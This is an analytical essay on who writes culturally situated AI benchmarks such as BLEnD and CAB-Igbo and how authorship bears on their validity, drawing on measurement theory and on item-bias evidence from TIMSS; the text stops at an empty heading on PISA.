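# Who Writes Cultural AI Evaluations, and Whether It Affects Their Validity

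## What a culturally situated evaluation is and who makes one

A culturally situated evaluation tests whether an AI model knows, respects or can reason about the life of a particular community, such as a nation, a region, an ethnic group or the speakers of one language. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. BLEnD, a 2024 benchmark of everyday knowledge, has 52,600 question-and-answer pairs in 13 languages about life in 16 countries and regions, including Algeria, both Koreas and Northern Nigeria. CAB-Igbo, from 2026, is far smaller and covers one people, the Igbo of southern Nigeria, with 296 questions, each in English and Igbo.

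An item is one question or task in a benchmark, along with whatever is needed to score it. One CAB-Igbo item concerns the kola nut, which is used in Igbo kinship and hospitality rituals. The model has to say how a family interprets a nut that breaks into exactly five lobes. The multiple-choice form has four options. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) drew the wrong options from Western defaults, customs of other ethnic groups and generalizations about Africa as a whole, so that a mistake also suggests what the model relied on instead.

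The answer key is the set of responses that count as correct. For a multiple-choice item it is a single letter, but for an open question it can be much looser. One BLEnD question is about which subject matters most in the education of gifted children. Algerian respondents gave answers including mathematics, music and drawing, and one did not know. The key to such a question is a record of what a handful of people said, which can't be looked up elsewhere.

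Evaluators use a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an open answer or an image, when no answer key could list every good response. CAB-Igbo also includes its questions without answer options, and the model has to explain the custom in two to four sentences. A native speaker scores the explanation from zero to two on each of four criteria, which are roughly whether it is true to the culture, how complete it is, how good the language is, and whether the manner suits the situation.

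Cultural evaluations are meant to measure what researchers usually call cultural competence. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model's ability to respond appropriately to regional norms, moral frameworks, idioms and political identities. Its close reading of 20 benchmarks shows that benchmark makers mean different things by it.

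Some evaluations test knowledge of facts about a culture, such as what people eat at a festival. Others test agreement with a group's norms and values. NormAd gives the model everyday etiquette scenarios from 75 countries, such as a guest keeping his shoes on in the host's living room, and has it judge whether the behaviour is acceptable there. Benchmarks that draw on the World Values Survey compare a model's answers with those of national samples on questions such as whether most people can be trusted. A third kind tests for stereotypes. In a typical item from BBQ, a well-known stereotype benchmark, the model reads about a grandfather and his grandson and has to say which of them struggled with a phone app. The text gives no hint, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. AlKhamissi and colleagues also describe culture as something people perform in a given conversation or story, and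 observe that most prominent benchmarks keep to facts and survey-style attitudes.

The choice of authors depends on which sense of "culturally situated" is meant. One resident can establish which day the town's market falls on, but not what the town thinks about divorce.

### Five jobs, often several people

"Who wrote this benchmark?" rarely has one answer, because the work splits into at least five jobs, the authoring roles.

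Someone first defines the concept. CAB-Igbo divides Igbo culture into six domains: family and kinship, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs, and social etiquette. Trade apprenticeship, for which the Igbo are well known in Nigeria, has no domain of its own, and whoever draws up such a list makes many choices like this before anyone writes a question. Someone then writes the items, and someone sets the answer key, which can be separate work, as it was for the Algerian respondents. Someone checks the items for factual errors, stilted language, and questions that make no sense in the place they are about. Finally, someone scores the models' outputs, though a few lines of code can score multiple-choice answers.

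A researcher, a crowdworker, a company's staff, a village elder or an AI model can fill any of the five roles, but in practice researchers usually do. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, reviewed 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that researchers were the dominant creators, with community volunteers and crowdworkers a small minority.

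Different kinds of people can fill these roles. For CAB-Igbo, the research team set the domains and the rubric, linguists and other native speakers reviewed the items and changed or removed any they could not agree on, and a native speaker scored the open answers. The team also tried using an AI model as the scorer. A company could divide the work differently. It could define the concept and draft every item in English at its head office, hire local speakers for an afternoon to check the translations, and truthfully describe the result as a benchmark that native speakers had verified. Both benchmarks would have insiders among their authors, but the insiders would have done different work.

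### Degrees of belonging

An insider is a person who belongs to the community an evaluation is about, and an outsider is an author who does not, whether a researcher, a company or an AI model. But people can belong to a community by residence, language, descent or practice, and may belong in some of these ways and not others.

A woman who grew up in an Igbo town and moved to Houston twenty years ago speaks the language and is Igbo by descent. She may know the burial customs better than her cousins at home but have no idea what teenagers there now do at New Year. Sometimes an emigrant is the only insider available. BLEnD, for example, covers North Korea, and almost anyone a foreign researcher can reach to answer questions about North Korea has left it.

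Urban graduates raise the opposite difficulty. They live in the country and speak its language, but they are also the people online recruitment platforms find first. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise cultural benchmarks for repeatedly favouring Western and urban users, treating nation states as cultures, and treating individual annotators as representatives of a whole culture. A graduate in Lagos may be an insider on some questions about Nigeria but not on others.

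People who speak the language but come from another region are even harder to classify, because they look ideal on paper. Uzor and colleagues built their test around two Igbo states for this reason. Imo is the reference point for standard Igbo and is well represented online, while Ebonyi's dialect has little presence online. A linguist from Imo who checks an item about Ebonyi shares a language and, broadly, an ancestry with people there, but might still delete a real local custom as a mistake.

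Researchers who belong to the community they study know it first-hand, and they also know what existing benchmarks look like and what reviewers expect. Their knowledge of the field is useful, but it may lead them to write the kinds of questions the field already has. It is therefore best to treat "insider" as a matter of degree and to state how the people in each role belong to the community. The common phrase "verified by native speakers" identifies only the verifiers' language, not their other ties to the community.

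### Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria

BLEnD shows that different people can fill the different roles in making an evaluation, even when locals have a large part in it. Uzor and colleagues credit it with letting locals ask their own questions about everyday life. But they also quote one of its items, "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in Northern Nigeria?", and another about what people there do to celebrate Halloween, and write that neither practice exists in these communities. Two of Uzor's colleagues on CAB-Igbo, Seid Muhie Yimam and Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, also co-wrote BLEnD, and Muhammad holds a post at Bayero University in Kano, the largest city in northern Nigeria.

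The items came from reusing the same questions across countries. BLEnD gathered questions from people in the participating countries and turned them into templates, with "your country" in place of a name. It then put the same templates, in translation, to respondents everywhere, filling in the name of each place. "What is the main dish for Thanksgiving in your country?" makes sense to ask an American, and the United States is one of the countries in the set. The Nigerian version needed only a substitution, so nobody had to think about Northern Nigeria to produce it.

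The definition of the concept was hardly at fault, since everyday knowledge of food and holidays is as good a thing to test in Kano as in Chicago. As far as the data show, the answer key was not at fault either. BLEnD's respondents could mark a question as not applicable, and in Algeria, which received the same two templates, all five did so for both Thanksgiving and Halloween. The people who set the key there recorded the problem. If their counterparts in Northern Nigeria did the same, the insiders in that role did their job there too.

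The failure lies in item writing, where a question that an insider could reasonably ask about one country became an outsider's question about fifteen others. Checking then failed too, because the items stayed in the published set despite five "not applicable" marks out of five, about as clear a signal as checking can give.

BLEnD can fairly be defended on the grounds that comparing countries requires asking the same question in each, even if the question sometimes doesn't fit. The absence of Halloween in Kano also seems to be a piece of cultural knowledge, which a model lacks if it describes costumes and sweets there. But the question's wording presupposes the custom, and an answer key with no positive answers cannot reward a model for rejecting the premise unless the scorer adds a rule for it. If the scorer skips such items instead, no model loses marks on them and the direct harm is small.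 Uzor and colleagues give two examples and no count, so their criticism does not by itself establish that BLEnD's scores for Northern Nigeria are inaccurate.

The larger drawback of templates is probably that they leave out questions specific to one place, because each template has to make sense in many places. A question about the Durbar, the horseback procession that marks the end of Ramadan in Kano, cannot become a template because it would make no sense in Mexico, though someone in Kano writing only for Kano might well start with it.

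### A pledge that leaves the author open

Who writes cultural evaluations has recently become a practical matter for the large AI companies. The Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

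One of the two pledges is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, says the aim is for AI systems to be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases". According to the newspaper Greater Kashmir, the companies are to work with governments and "local ecosystems" on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and note that it is not binding.

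"Local ecosystems" might mean a university department, a start-up or the residents of a village, and the reported wording does not assign any of the five roles to them. A company could keep the pledge by paying local speakers to translate an English benchmark, or by having a community do the whole job, from the concept to the scoring, which would take longer and cost more. The cheaper option is fine if both produce scores that support the same conclusions about a model. Otherwise, a company that chose it could keep the pledge and still not find out how well its model serves the people concerned.

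Average scores alone cannot show whether a change of authors changes what a test measures. New authors may write harder items, which lowers every model's score without changing what the test measures. The average can also stay the same while the test starts to reward knowledge of American holidays instead of Hausa ones. Measurement theorists treat this as a question of validity, meaning whether the evidence supports how people interpret a score.

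In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a research contest that extended BLEnD to more than 30 pairs of language and culture, one team's system scored about 98 percent on the original benchmark's Hausa portion for Nigeria, and another team's scored about 77 percent. We might draw a different conclusion about how well each system knows everyday life in Northern Nigeria if people in Kano had written the questions from scratch, or if somebody else had set the answer key. The general question is whether changing the author in any one of the five roles changes what a score means when the community and the intended concept stay the same.

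## What measurement theory says about authorship

Psychologists faced a version of this question decades before anyone tested a language model, when they tried to measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. They call such a quality a construct, and cultural competence is one too. Researchers can check whether a model correctly explains what a five-lobed kola nut means, but they have to infer its cultural competence from many such answers. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

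*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to gather evidence of a test's validity when there is no outside standard to check it against. An employer who picks workers with a block puzzle can compare the scores with the workers' later performance. No similar check shows who is prone to anxiety, so the tester has to write down what a theory of anxiety predicts and see whether the scores fit. In one of the paper's illustrations, a test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern supports interpreting the test as a measure of anxiety rather than of academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of predicted relations a nomological network.

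A benchmark of everyday life in Kano needs a similar set of predictions. If it measures what its makers intend, people in Kano should find the higher-scoring models more useful, and a model that sees only the answer options should do no better than chance. Anyone can check these predictions without knowing who wrote the items.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe content validity, a more direct route for testers who care about the tested material itself. The tester defines a universe of possible items and samples it systematically. A spelling examiner can draw words from a dictionary, but no comparable list exists for daily life in Kano, so whoever writes a benchmark about it has to decide what the universe contains as well as how to sample it.

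Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later combined the separate kinds of validity into one in a 1989 chapter that Shepard's *Evaluating Test Validity* calls a landmark. His 1995 restatement, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two threats that he thinks operate in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure, as a test of Igbo life would if it skipped trade apprenticeship. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. It can make a test too hard, as when badly written Hausa leads a model that knows the custom to answer wrongly, or too easy, as when three of the four options are absurd.

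People can disagree about what is irrelevant to a test. Messick's example is skill in explaining mathematical ideas, which is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American mathematics teachers wanted to assess. Fluency in Igbo is similarly a distraction in a test of what a model knows about Igbo burials, but arguably a large part of what matters in a test of whether it could talk to a bereaved family.

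### Four levels where an author's background can enter

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computer science. They complain that people who build computer systems confuse a construct with whatever the system computes. In one of their cases, American healthcare providers used a model to find the patients with the greatest care needs, and the model measured need by the cost of care. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with comparable needs, so the model passed over many Black patients. The designers had a clear idea of need, but they made an error in using cost to measure it.

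Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same thinking to generative AI with a four-level scheme adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is the whole range of things people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which spells out what an observer would see if the concept were present. For a benchmark, the measurement instrument is the items, answer key, rubric and scoring rules. The measurements are the resulting scores.

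At the level of the background concept, an author's experience affects which meanings come to mind. A trader in Onitsha, thinking about what Igbo culture includes, might start with apprenticeship. A foreign researcher might start with masquerades and the new yam festival, because books and websites about the Igbo do.

Researchers commit to such starting points when they define the systematized concept. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, a Google Research paper by Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), describes how the team developed its own. They collected cultural elements from prominent benchmarks, expanded the list with help from a language model, reconciled it with reading in anthropology, sociology and linguistics, and circulated the draft among all the coauthors. The vocabulary covers fashion, cuisine, sports, celebrities and weddings. It has no topic for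 work or kinship, although family and kinship is one of CAB-Igbo's six domains. Dev and colleagues call their list illustrative and say they built it mainly through thought experiments about geographic cultures, so the omission isn't a claim that kinship doesn't matter. But a company that used the list unchanged as a test would not learn how its model answers kinship questions, such as who inherits a compound.

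Background also matters in the choice of annotators. Wallach and colleagues' running example is counting demeaning statements about social groups in a model's output. They consider three kinds of annotator: sociolinguists, who are good at spotting linguistic patterns; members of the groups, who bring their own experience; and crowdworkers, who are cheap but may need more training. The choice has the most effect when the definition is loose. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotype benchmarks, received only a general idea of what a stereotype is. They had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalization about a group counted as one, and could reach different answers.

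Authors matter least at the level of the measurements. A multiple-choice score is the same whoever runs the program, though someone still decides which models to run and whether to report results on the English or the Igbo version of a question. Scores for open answers depend more on the scorer. Someone who has never attended an Igbo funeral may give full marks to an explanation of one that an elder would find shallow.

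Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without writing a definition in between. The author's assumptions are then implicit in the items, where people outside the project have trouble finding them. A resident of Kano can readily object to a written list of what counts as everyday life, but would have to read thousands of items to infer that list.

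### The argument that authorship matters

The worry about outside authors usually comes as a single intuition, but it has four steps:

1. Authors write items from what they know.
2. What any author knows about a community is uneven.
3. The items therefore cover some parts of the construct heavily and others thinly or not at all.
4. The score therefore misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of the whole construct.

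The first step is roughly right but too narrow, because authors also write from what they can easily look up. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) reports that one contributor to SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, wrote 117 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It seems unlikely that anyone knows 117 such dates from memory. An outsider's items will therefore tend to follow what encyclopedias cover.

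The second step is hard to dispute, but it applies to everyone, including the Lagos graduate and the Houston emigrant, who have gaps too. On its own, the argument therefore supports using several authors whose gaps differ. It favours insiders only to the extent that their gaps are smaller or less important.

The third step depends on what the benchmark claims to cover. A test of Igbo festivals can leave out bus fares without underrepresenting its subject. A plan can also break the link between what authors know and what the benchmark covers. If the team fixes its domains in advance and requires fifty items on each, an author who knows little about funerals still has to write fifty items about them. Uneven knowledge may then lead to shallow items, or it may already have shaped the list of domains.

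Authors' choices about what to include can change which model scores higher. In an invented example, a benchmark has two kinds of item, festivals and everyday life. Model A gets 90 percent of the festival items and 50 percent of the everyday items right, while model B gets 70 percent and 60 percent. Authors who know the community mainly through its festivals might write 80 festival items and 20 everyday ones, and model A would lead by 82 to 68. Authors who live there and think first of school fees and landlords might write 20 festival items and 80 everyday ones, and model B would lead by 62 to 58.

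Every item in both versions could be accurate, clear and correctly keyed. If *w* is the share of festival items, A scores 50 + 40*w* and B scores 60 + 10*w*, so A outscores B only when festival items make up more than a third of the test.

The ranking flips because the models have different strengths. If B had scored 70 on festivals and only 40 on everyday life, A would lead under any mixture, and authors' uneven coverage would not change the ranking. It could still mislead about the level, because A scores 58 on one version and 82 on the other. So the fourth step holds for levels whenever a model does better on some parts of the construct than on others, but for rankings only when different models are stronger on different parts.

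Publishing the festival and everyday scores separately removes much of the problem, since readers can then apply their own weights. It doesn't help with a part of life that no item covers, because there is no score to publish.

It is also unclear which weights would be right. Messick recommends sampling tasks by their functional importance, which he says can mean either what people do in a domain or what distinguishes the experts in it. For a community's way of life, these two criteria conflict. The first would give more weight to school fees, while the second, applied to what a respected elder knows that others don't, would probably give more weight to ritual. Choosing between them is a decision about the concept, so more evidence about models can't settle it.

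### The reply that a good item is good whoever wrote it

Validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so on one view the author's identity doesn't matter. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and Messick likewise treats validity as a property of what scores mean, not of the test. If a Dane who had never left Aarhus wrote the kola-nut item with the same wording, options and key as the Igbo team, every model would do exactly as well on it, and any evidence for or against the Igbo team's version would apply to the Dane's.

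The reply seems correct for a single item whose answer key others can check. It also guards against treating an insider's authorship of a benchmark as evidence about the scores, since a careless insider can write an ambiguous question as easily as anyone else.

The reply doesn't apply to a whole benchmark, because coverage is a property of the full set of items. In the invented example, no reviewer, however good, could find fault by checking the questions one at a time. Someone would have to notice what was missing, and people mostly notice such gaps when they know the place.

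The reply also assumes that somebody can tell a good item from a bad one. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a case where this is difficult: a researcher checks a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. They expect even a routine report to describe the psychiatrist's qualifications and how much contact he had with the patients, so that readers can judge his ratings. Many cultural answer keys depend on the same kind of judgement. If the only evidence that a greeting is rude in Ebonyi is that the author wrote so, it matters a great deal whether the author has lived there.

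Authorship is therefore indirect evidence of an item's validity, and it matters less as better evidence comes in. If forty residents of Ebonyi checked the item and thirty-eight agreed with the answer key, the author's birthplace adds little information.

Another difficulty is that people can define the same trait differently. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two researchers who both study aggressiveness. One means open assault on other people, and the other includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that a test user who rejects the author's theory has to validate the test again. People could disagree about cultural competence in the same way. A company might define it as getting facts right, while the people concerned care more about whether the model speaks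 of the dead with respect. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values and that people wrongly treat them as technical. The company could adopt the other definition without hiring anybody, but it would first have to learn what that definition was.

### Participation as a condition of validity

Culturally responsive evaluation, an approach to evaluating schools and social programmes, makes a stronger claim. Its best-known proponents are Hood, Hopson and Kirkhart, who wrote *Culturally Responsive Evaluation* (2017). The approach grew out of criticism of evaluators who treated Western methods as universal. Karen Kirkhart's idea of multicultural validity concerns whether conclusions hold across cultural contexts. She argues that support for a conclusion can come from sound method, from its fit with the life experience of the people concerned, and from the quality of the relationships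 within the evaluation.

Rodney Hopson goes further, arguing, in Zahra and colleagues' summary, that an evaluation is epistemologically incomplete without meaningful participation from the affected communities. Zahra and colleagues call participation "a validity requirement", meaning that communities should help define what counts as good performance, not just answer surveys or check finished items.

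On a modest reading, participation is a good way to get coverage and answer keys right, and the argument from uneven knowledge already supports that. Similarly, an American Evaluation Association task force wrote in *Cultural Reading of the Program Evaluation Standards* that information should reflect multiple cultural perspectives and be credible to multicultural audiences.

On the strict reading, an evaluation made without participation is defective even if its content is perfect. Two benchmarks with identical wording, one made with people in Kano and one made without them, would give every model the same scores. If only one is valid, the difference must lie outside the scores.

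Wallach and colleagues include the consequences of the measuring process itself in consequential validity. They note that people whom nobody consulted about the definition may feel excluded, even if researchers ask for their views later. By this account, the two benchmarks differ. Messick also includes social consequences within validity, but he writes that adverse consequences make the use of a test invalid only if they stem from a flaw such as underrepresentation. By his standard, leaving people out may be wrong, but the two benchmarks' scores still mean the same thing. Zahra and colleagues cite Messick's 1989 chapter for their view that a score is "consequentially invalid" if it guides deployment in a setting the benchmark wasn't designed for. His 1995 article would support them only when the setting exposes a flaw in what the score means.

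The strict claim is most convincing when an evaluation measures the community's own wishes. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) had blind people in Britain and residents of two Indian states help define an appropriate image of objects from their own lives. How people want others to depict their boats or canes depends on those people, whereas the date of a market does not depend on who records it. Even so, Johnson and colleagues treat their participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of everyone who shares their identity.

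Treating participation as a condition of validity also fits awkwardly with the usual view, which Jacobs and Wallach stress, that validity is a matter of degree. A benchmark can have a little participation in one role and a lot in another. The claim has also been tested less than its confident wording suggests. Hood, Hopson and Kirkhart themselves note that most writing in their field treats either theory or practice, and very little combines them.

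### What insiders and outsiders can each see

The sociologist Robert Merton addressed the underlying dispute in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), when some scholars were arguing that only Black historians could truly understand Black history. Merton distinguished a strong doctrine, that insiders have a monopoly on certain knowledge, from a weaker one, that they have privileged access to it. He objected that everyone belongs to more than one group. If only Black scholars can understand Black people, then by the same reasoning only Black women can understand Black women, and the group of qualified people keeps shrinking.

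Merton allowed that position can make a difference. Insiders often have firsthand knowledge of a way of life that outsiders struggle to get from reading. Outsiders may ask about things that seem odd to them but that members find too ordinary to mention. This suggests that insiders and outsiders would leave different gaps in a benchmark. Residents of Kano may never write an item about how to pay for a shared taxi, because everybody there knows, though a model could get it wrong. An outsider who once had trouble paying the fare would think of it, but would need a resident to supply the answer.

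Standpoint theorists, including the feminist philosophers Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, argue more specifically that people in subordinate positions can come to see how power works in ways that those who benefit from it tend to miss. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as domestic servants in white American households and came to know those families in ways the families did not know themselves. Most standpoint theorists add that this insight takes work and reflection, and doesn't come automatically with belonging to a group. The theory gives a reason to seek out maids, migrants or minority-dialect speakers to write items about how institutions treat people, but much less reason to prefer them for items about public holidays.

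Anthropologists use a related distinction between emic and etic description, which the linguist Kenneth Pike introduced in the 1950s. An emic description uses a culture's own categories, for example by explaining what each number of lobes in a kola nut signifies. An etic description uses general categories that let an observer compare cultures, for example by filing the kola nut custom under "hospitality rituals". A benchmark that ranks models across sixteen countries needs etic categories. A problem arises when an author treats one culture's category as general, which the psychologist John Berry called an imposed etic. The question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria is a clear example.

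Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Computational hermeneutics*, drawing on the tradition of literary and historical interpretation, that every reading of a cultural matter takes a particular point of view and that several valid readings can coexist. This undermines both the outsider's claim to neutrality and an answer key that accepts only one insider's reading of a proverb as correct.

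### Signs that an author has changed the measurement

If authorship changes what an evaluation measures, the effect should be detectable. The cleanest comparison would change the person in one role while keeping the community and the written definition the same. Keeping the definition fixed is important because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, when two instruments with different definitions disagree, it is hard to tell whether the definitions or the instruments are responsible.

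Differences in topic coverage are the easiest trace of authorship to find. Someone who doesn't know who wrote which items sorts them by topic, and the proportions are then compared across authors. A mismatch alone proves only that the authors sampled topics differently. It affects scores when models do better on some topics than on others, as models A and B do.

Different answer keys are a more direct sign, but only if an outsider's key differs from insiders' keys by more than those keys differ from one another. Insiders disagree among themselves, as the five Algerians did about gifted children. A larger difference may mean that the outsider made a mistake or recorded an older or more official version of the custom.

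Items written by insiders might be harder than those written by outsiders because insiders know obscure things that still belong to the construct, or because they write in a dialect that models read badly, even though the construct covers only customs. Messick would call the second case construct-irrelevant difficulty. In tests for people, developers look for it by checking for differential item functioning, where an item is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability. Wrong answers can also help distinguish the two cases. Cronbach and Meehl mention students who failed a mathematics test because they misread the questions, and a model's explanation of its answer can similarly show whether it didn't know the custom or misunderstood the sentence.

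A change in how models rank matters most to people choosing between them, but on a small benchmark it can happen by chance. CAB-Igbo has 296 items. On a test of that size, the standard error of the difference between scores of 62 and 58 percent is about four points if the two models' errors are independent. The four-point lead in the invented example would therefore be only about one standard error, which is weak evidence that one model is better. The test would need around 1,200 items for the same lead to reach two standard errors.

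The most informative sign that authorship affects validity would be a difference in how well insider-written and outsider-written benchmarks correlate with an external criterion. For example, residents of Kano could use several models for a month and rate how well each one served them. If their ratings correlate more closely with scores on the insider-written benchmark, there is more reason to think that benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Agreement between two benchmarks with the same weakness wouldn't be a substitute because, as Jacobs and Wallach warn, matching an unvalidated measure gives false security.

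If the raters and the item writers come from the same university department, the correlation between ratings and benchmark scores may partly reflect their shared tastes. The correlation is also imprecise when few models are tested. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.9, so comparing two authors would require either many more models or a very large difference between the benchmarks.

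## Evidence from tests for people: changing who writes or chooses the questions

Researchers who test people have long changed who picks the questions and then rescored the results. Most of their evidence is about experts who chose or checked items that someone else had written. In 1972, the American psychologist Robert Williams published the best-known test written by a member of a community for that community.

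### Items that are harder for one group

Suppose 300 town pupils and 300 farm pupils take a reasoning test. Question 7 is a number puzzle, and question 8 asks them to plan a journey on an underground railway map. A tester sorts the pupils by their score on the rest of the test and calculates the percentage at each level who answer each of these two questions correctly.

| Score on the rest of the test | Town pupils | Farm pupils | Question 7 correct, town / farm | Question 8 correct, town / farm |
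|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 150 | 30% / 30% | 30% / 10% |
| Middle | 100 | 100 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 30% |
| High | 150 | 50 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 60% |
| All pupils | 300 | 300 | 62% / 45% | 62% / 25% |

The farm pupils do worse on both questions overall. The 17-point gap on question 7 exists only because more farm pupils scored low on the rest of the test, and farm and town pupils with similar scores do equally well on it. Question 8 shows differential item functioning, because it is 20 points harder for farm pupils than for town pupils of the same overall ability. The tester has to decide whether experience of railway maps is part of what the test is meant to measure, as it would be in a test of how well people know city life.

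Another method for finding such items, which *Identifying Item Bias* explains step by step, estimates each item's difficulty separately for the two groups, centres both sets of estimates, and plots one against the other. Items far from the diagonal are suspect. Centring removes any overall difference between the groups, so the plot reveals only items that differ from the rest. If every question relied on town life, farm pupils would lose marks throughout the test and no single question would stand out. Matching pupils by total score would also miss this bias.

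Comparing scores with an outside criterion may not reveal bias either. *Biased test items and differential validity* used a simple statistical model in which two groups had identical ability but the test was profoundly biased. The correlation between test score and criterion differed only a little between the groups, so a standard study would have been barely more likely to detect the difference than to report one where none existed. This is probably because a penalty shared by a whole group leaves the order of people within it much the same, and correlation depends mostly on that order. So scores on a benchmark of life in Kano could agree well with residents' ratings of the models and still understate how much every model knows.

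### Whether reviewers can spot them

Barbara Plake explained in *A Comparison of a Statistical and Subjective Procedure to Ascertain Item Validity* (1980) that statistical checks were often sophisticated and costly, so an alternative was to have reviewers read the items and pick out those that looked biased. A benchmark team does much the same when it asks native speakers to review its questions. The method works only if reviewers can tell from reading an item how people will do on it.

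Isaac Bejar, of the Educational Testing Service, asked subject experts to predict how difficult each item on the Test of Standard Written English would be, and how well it would separate strong from weak examinees. Even after long training, the experts were not very accurate, and they could not say what made an item hard. Bejar cites earlier evidence that raters can rank mathematics items by difficulty, so the skill may depend on the subject. Spotting a biased item should be harder than making these predictions, because the reviewer has to predict a difference between two groups.

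Reviewers may be right even when their judgments don't match the statistics. *Extent of Overlap among Four Item Bias Methods* (1982) applied four statistical methods to the reading and mathematics parts of a commercial school test. The correlations among their results were moderate at best, so a reviewer could agree with one method and contradict another.

Evidence about people judging items for their own community comes from TIMSS, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, which tests pupils in dozens of countries. For the 2003 round, somebody who knew each country's curriculum marked which mathematics items it covered for most eighth-graders. Hencke, Rutkowski and colleagues, in *Curriculum coverage and scale correlation on TIMSS 2003*, checked whether pupils did relatively badly on the items their country had marked as not covered. They compared each result with the one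 to expect from the country's general level and the item's general difficulty:

*residual = country's result on the item − country's average − item's average + overall average*

If a country averages 40 percent on a test, an item averages 60 percent worldwide and the whole test averages 50 percent worldwide, the country's expected result on that item is 50 percent. If the country gets 43 percent, its residual is −7 points.

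In 13 countries pupils did significantly worse on the uncovered items than on the covered ones, relative to expectation. In 10 countries they did significantly better, and in the rest the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The experts were probably right about what the curriculum covered, since that is written down, but coverage was a poor guide to what pupils found relatively hard.

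For a cultural benchmark, a linguist from Ebonyi may be an excellent judge of whether a question about funerals has the right answer but a poor judge of whether models will find it difficult. Foreigners did not mark the same items in the TIMSS exercise, so it can't show whether locals judged better than outsiders would have.

### Countries choosing their own questions

In its Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis, TIMSS also rescores all countries on each country's selection of the items that belong to its curriculum. It computes every country's score on Singapore's selection alone, then on Korea's, Japan's and so on. The selections can be very different. In third-grade mathematics in the 1995 round, according to TIMSS, the Netherlands accepted items worth 23 percent of the score points and the United States accepted all of them.

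*The Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis*, from the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center, reports the 2019 results. In fourth-grade mathematics, most participants scored within one or two points of their full-test score on the items they selected, on a scale where the average country scored 523. Russia had the largest gain, at 16 points. Gains were larger in fourth-grade science. Singapore, which accepted only about a quarter of the items, scored 80 points higher on them than on the full test, and Japan and Chinese Taipei scored 24 to 30 points higher on their own selections.

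The Center gives two reasons why standings hardly changed. Most countries accepted most items, so the selections overlap heavily. The items a country rejected also tended to be hard everywhere, so dropping them raised other countries' scores too. Korea's pupils scored 604 on the science items Korea chose and 588 on the full set, but most other countries also did better on Korea's items. Hencke and colleagues used a more elaborate scoring method for 2003 and found that the choice of items had no statistically significant effect on any country's standing.

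That conclusion is right about the table as a whole, but some pairs of countries did change places, most clearly on the items Russia selected. TIMSS's *The Test-Curriculum Matching Analysis* for 2011 lists the percentage of correct answers on each country's selection. In fourth-grade mathematics, Russia accepted items worth only 65 of 184 score points. They were no easier overall, since the international average was 50 percent both on them and on the full test. But Azerbaijan rose from 43 percent on the full test to 51 percent on Russia's items, and Croatia from 48 to 54, while England fell from 60 to 55 and New Zealand from 46 to 40. New Zealand went from three percentage points ahead of Azerbaijan to eleven behind.

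Similarly, in 2019 Bulgaria trailed Finland by 17 points on the full mathematics test but led by 14 on Russia's selection. Sampling error can't explain reversals this large. One plausible explanation is that some countries teach arithmetic in an order closer to Russia's. Azerbaijan's pupils averaged 45 percent on the items their own country's experts chose, so the Russian selection suited Azerbaijan better than its own did. The mix of questions affected the scores, but the nationality of the people who chose them only roughly predicted which countries would benefit.

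The organisers acknowledge that the analysis cannot reveal underrepresentation when a topic in a national curriculum is missing from the test, because countries can remove items but can't add any.

### Preferred items in PISA

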